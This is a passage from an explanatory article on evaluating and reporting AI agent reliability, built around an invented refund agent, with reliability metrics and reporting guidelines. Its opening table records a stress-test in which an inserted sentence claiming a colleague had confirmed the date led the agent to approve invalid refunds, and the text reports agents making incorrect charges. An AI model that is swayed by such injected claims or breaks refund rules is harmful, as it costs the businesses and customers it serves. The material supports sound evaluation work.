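| Edit found by search: "Your colleague already confirmed the date" | 120 of 200 wrongly approved; 90 with an irrelevant sentence | Not tested |
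| All other edits | Search on 50 requests found a failing edit for 45; full list attached | None |
| Audited runs | 200 of 10,000, in two strata; 400 others to check the judge | 400 of 10,000, at random |
| Success rate in ordinary use | 91.9% ± 4.1 points; 89.0% if unclear cases count as errors | 90.0% ± 2.7 points |
| Judge's errors | Accepts 40% of failed runs, rejects 4% of successful ones | Accepts 24 of 40 failed runs, rejects 14 of 360 successful ones |
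| Reviewers | Refund staff, one per run, unaware of version and judge's verdict; agreement not measured | Same |
| Interval methods | Wilson for single shares; paired formula for the date edit; stratified formula for the audit | PPI++, combining the audit with the judge's verdicts |
| Planned in advance | Audit sizes, definition of a contradicted date, date edit | Audit size |
| Found afterwards | The cluster and the edit found by search | Nothing |

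Unlike the bare statement "92% agreement", the table shows that a program that approves every request would score only two points lower, that the old version of the agent approved most of the invalid requests, and that it was usually wrong when a customer's date contradicted the record. The shop has since replaced that version, so nearly everything the shop knows about where and why errors occur describes an agent it no longer uses.

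The new version's column is mostly empty, so readers can't tell whether the replacement model handles contradicted dates better or worse. Its estimated success rate is lower, but the intervals overlap too much for the shop to claim a difference. The entry on reviewers is the weakest in both columns, because only one person read each run and nobody knows whether a second would have agreed.

If the shop has room for only two sentences, it could write: "The old version decided 92% of 1,000 test requests correctly, but approved 60 of the 100 it should have denied. We have not run this test on the new version."

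### Twelve measures of reliability

The model report mostly describes how often the agent is right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of how dependably an agent works, in four groups that they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency over repeated runs | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
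| Robustness to changes | Success with tool faults, with altered data formats and with paraphrased instructions, each as a share of normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration: runs with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination: successful runs have higher stated confidence than failed ones. Brier score: combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

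Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. If the refund agent succeeds in all five runs of a request, or in none, the score is 1. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Because an agent that always fails scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three.

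Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after 24 faulty ones were removed. Each model ran every task five times, then attempted five paraphrases of it. The researchers also made tools fail at random and, after each task, asked the agents how confident they were.

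Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

The overall figure understates how much has changed. It averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness measures, which make up two ninths of the overall score, were already close to their maximum for most models. The low score for outcome consistency is more convincing because that measure had plenty of room to rise. But it comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the researchers used settings that minimise random variation where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

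### Should an evaluator combine the measures?

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score can hide them too, because it is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their severity. Suppose one refund agent breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 40% of runs, and another commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 10% of runs. Both have an expected harm of 0.10 and a safety score of 0.90, even though a shop might tolerate the first agent and switch off the second.

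Any general score also depends on the choice of measures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory: how well they recover from errors and how well people can govern them. If all measures are weighted equally, each new one reduces the weight of the others, so two agents may swap ranks even though neither has changed. The paper warns that rankings also vary with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

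Combining measures makes sense for a particular decision when the evaluator can justify the weights. Compared with the program that approves everything, the invented agent prevents 40 bad refunds but wrongly denies 20 good ones. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrongful denial costs the shop more than twice as much as a wrongful approval. The shop can debate that ratio, but nobody can say what one point of an equally weighted reliability score is worth. The shop should also publish the separate counts and set a limit on severe errors that applies regardless of gains elsewhere.

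### Existing guidance

No single published guideline covers all eleven items. The oldest relevant one is the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), which medical researchers proposed in 2011. Its 15 items include how the researchers chose the sample size, who the raters were and what training they had, what information they could see, whether they worked independently, and how uncertain the results are. An evaluator could use the list almost unchanged for a human audit. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends settling the main design and analysis questions before collecting data, and involving a statistician early.

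GRRAS is weaker on reference labels. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) followed it in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, when they prepared 240 biopsies for testing pathologists. They suggested two additions, which evaluators of agents also need: a description of the population behind the cases and an explanation of how the researchers set the reference diagnosis. In their study, three experts diagnosed every biopsy independently and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The paper also reports why 48 cases were ineligible, including 40 with poor slides or too little tissue.

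An evaluator who reports "high reliability" should say whether that describes the reviewers or the agent, because the word is used in two ways. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as a measurement's ability to distinguish between people or objects, and agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the dependability of an agent.

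The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices*, is closer to the shop's problem. It covers whether the tasks test the intended skill, whether a passing result means real success, and what developers disclose. The 13 disclosure items include reporting known flaws and their estimated effect, statistical significance, and comparisons with simple baselines. When the researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, none satisfied every disclosure item, and eight lacked any acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation. The checklist is for people who build and use benchmarks, and it has no item for counterfactual edits.

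Official guidance is still provisional. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on testing language models and agents with automatic benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, and comments closed on 31 March. Under the draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

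Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add variation between runs, the effect of paraphrases and separate scores for each kind of reliability. The comment comes from researchers promoting their own framework, but the first two additions would help any reader of an agent's results. In a companion document, NIST applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

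Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own tests and explicitly covers agents. This method may suit a shop with its own refund policy better than advice on public benchmarks does. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators record each change to their procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, completed the guidance in July 2026. Agents and the interpretation of results are outside its scope, although it notes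 that many of its practices apply to agents too.

For now, the shop would have to combine GRRAS for the human audit, the checklist for tasks and baselines, and the NIST draft for uncertainty and the wording of claims. It would also have to write its own rules for counterfactual edits.

### A minimum report for a small team

A small team may not have time to produce all of this. The model report uses human labels for 1,000 runs, which take more than 330 hours to read at 20 minutes per trace. Most of the other entries take little work because the team already knows which version it ran, which tasks it excluded and how many edits it tried.

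The minimum report therefore saves on reading and keeps the rest:

1. Two or three sentences on the version, dates, tasks, exclusions, runs per task and source of the labels.
2. The full table of decisions against the reference, where one exists, with the score of the program that always gives the most common answer.
3. A human review of 50 runs chosen at random and 25 of the type that most worries the team, with the two results kept separate. This takes about 25 hours.
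4. One edit that tests the most likely cause of errors, with a baseline edit, on 50 requests. Software can compare the decisions, so people only have to check the edited requests.
5. A list of what the team did not do.

This would be enough to find the invented agent's worst problem. If 70% of decisions on contradicted dates are wrong, a sample of 25 gives a margin of error of about 18 points, and even the low end of that range, about 52%, is far above the error rate on other requests. The claimed date's effect of 26 points would have a margin of about 15 points, so the team could still distinguish it from zero.

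The team gives up precision and can't make most comparisons between versions. If 46 of the 50 random runs are successful, the interval for the success rate is 81% to 97%. If none of the 50 runs has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 6%. With one reviewer per run, the team also can't tell how much the results depend on that person's reading of the policy. Without reference labels for a larger test, it can't estimate how often the agent wrongly approves invalid requests, because the random sample will contain only about five of them.

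Whether these losses are acceptable depends on what happens after the agent decides. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. If an employee approves every refund before payment, the minimum report may be enough, because the employee can catch many of the errors the report missed. If the agent pays customers directly, the shop should first add a second reviewer and read many more of the runs in which a mistake would be expensive.
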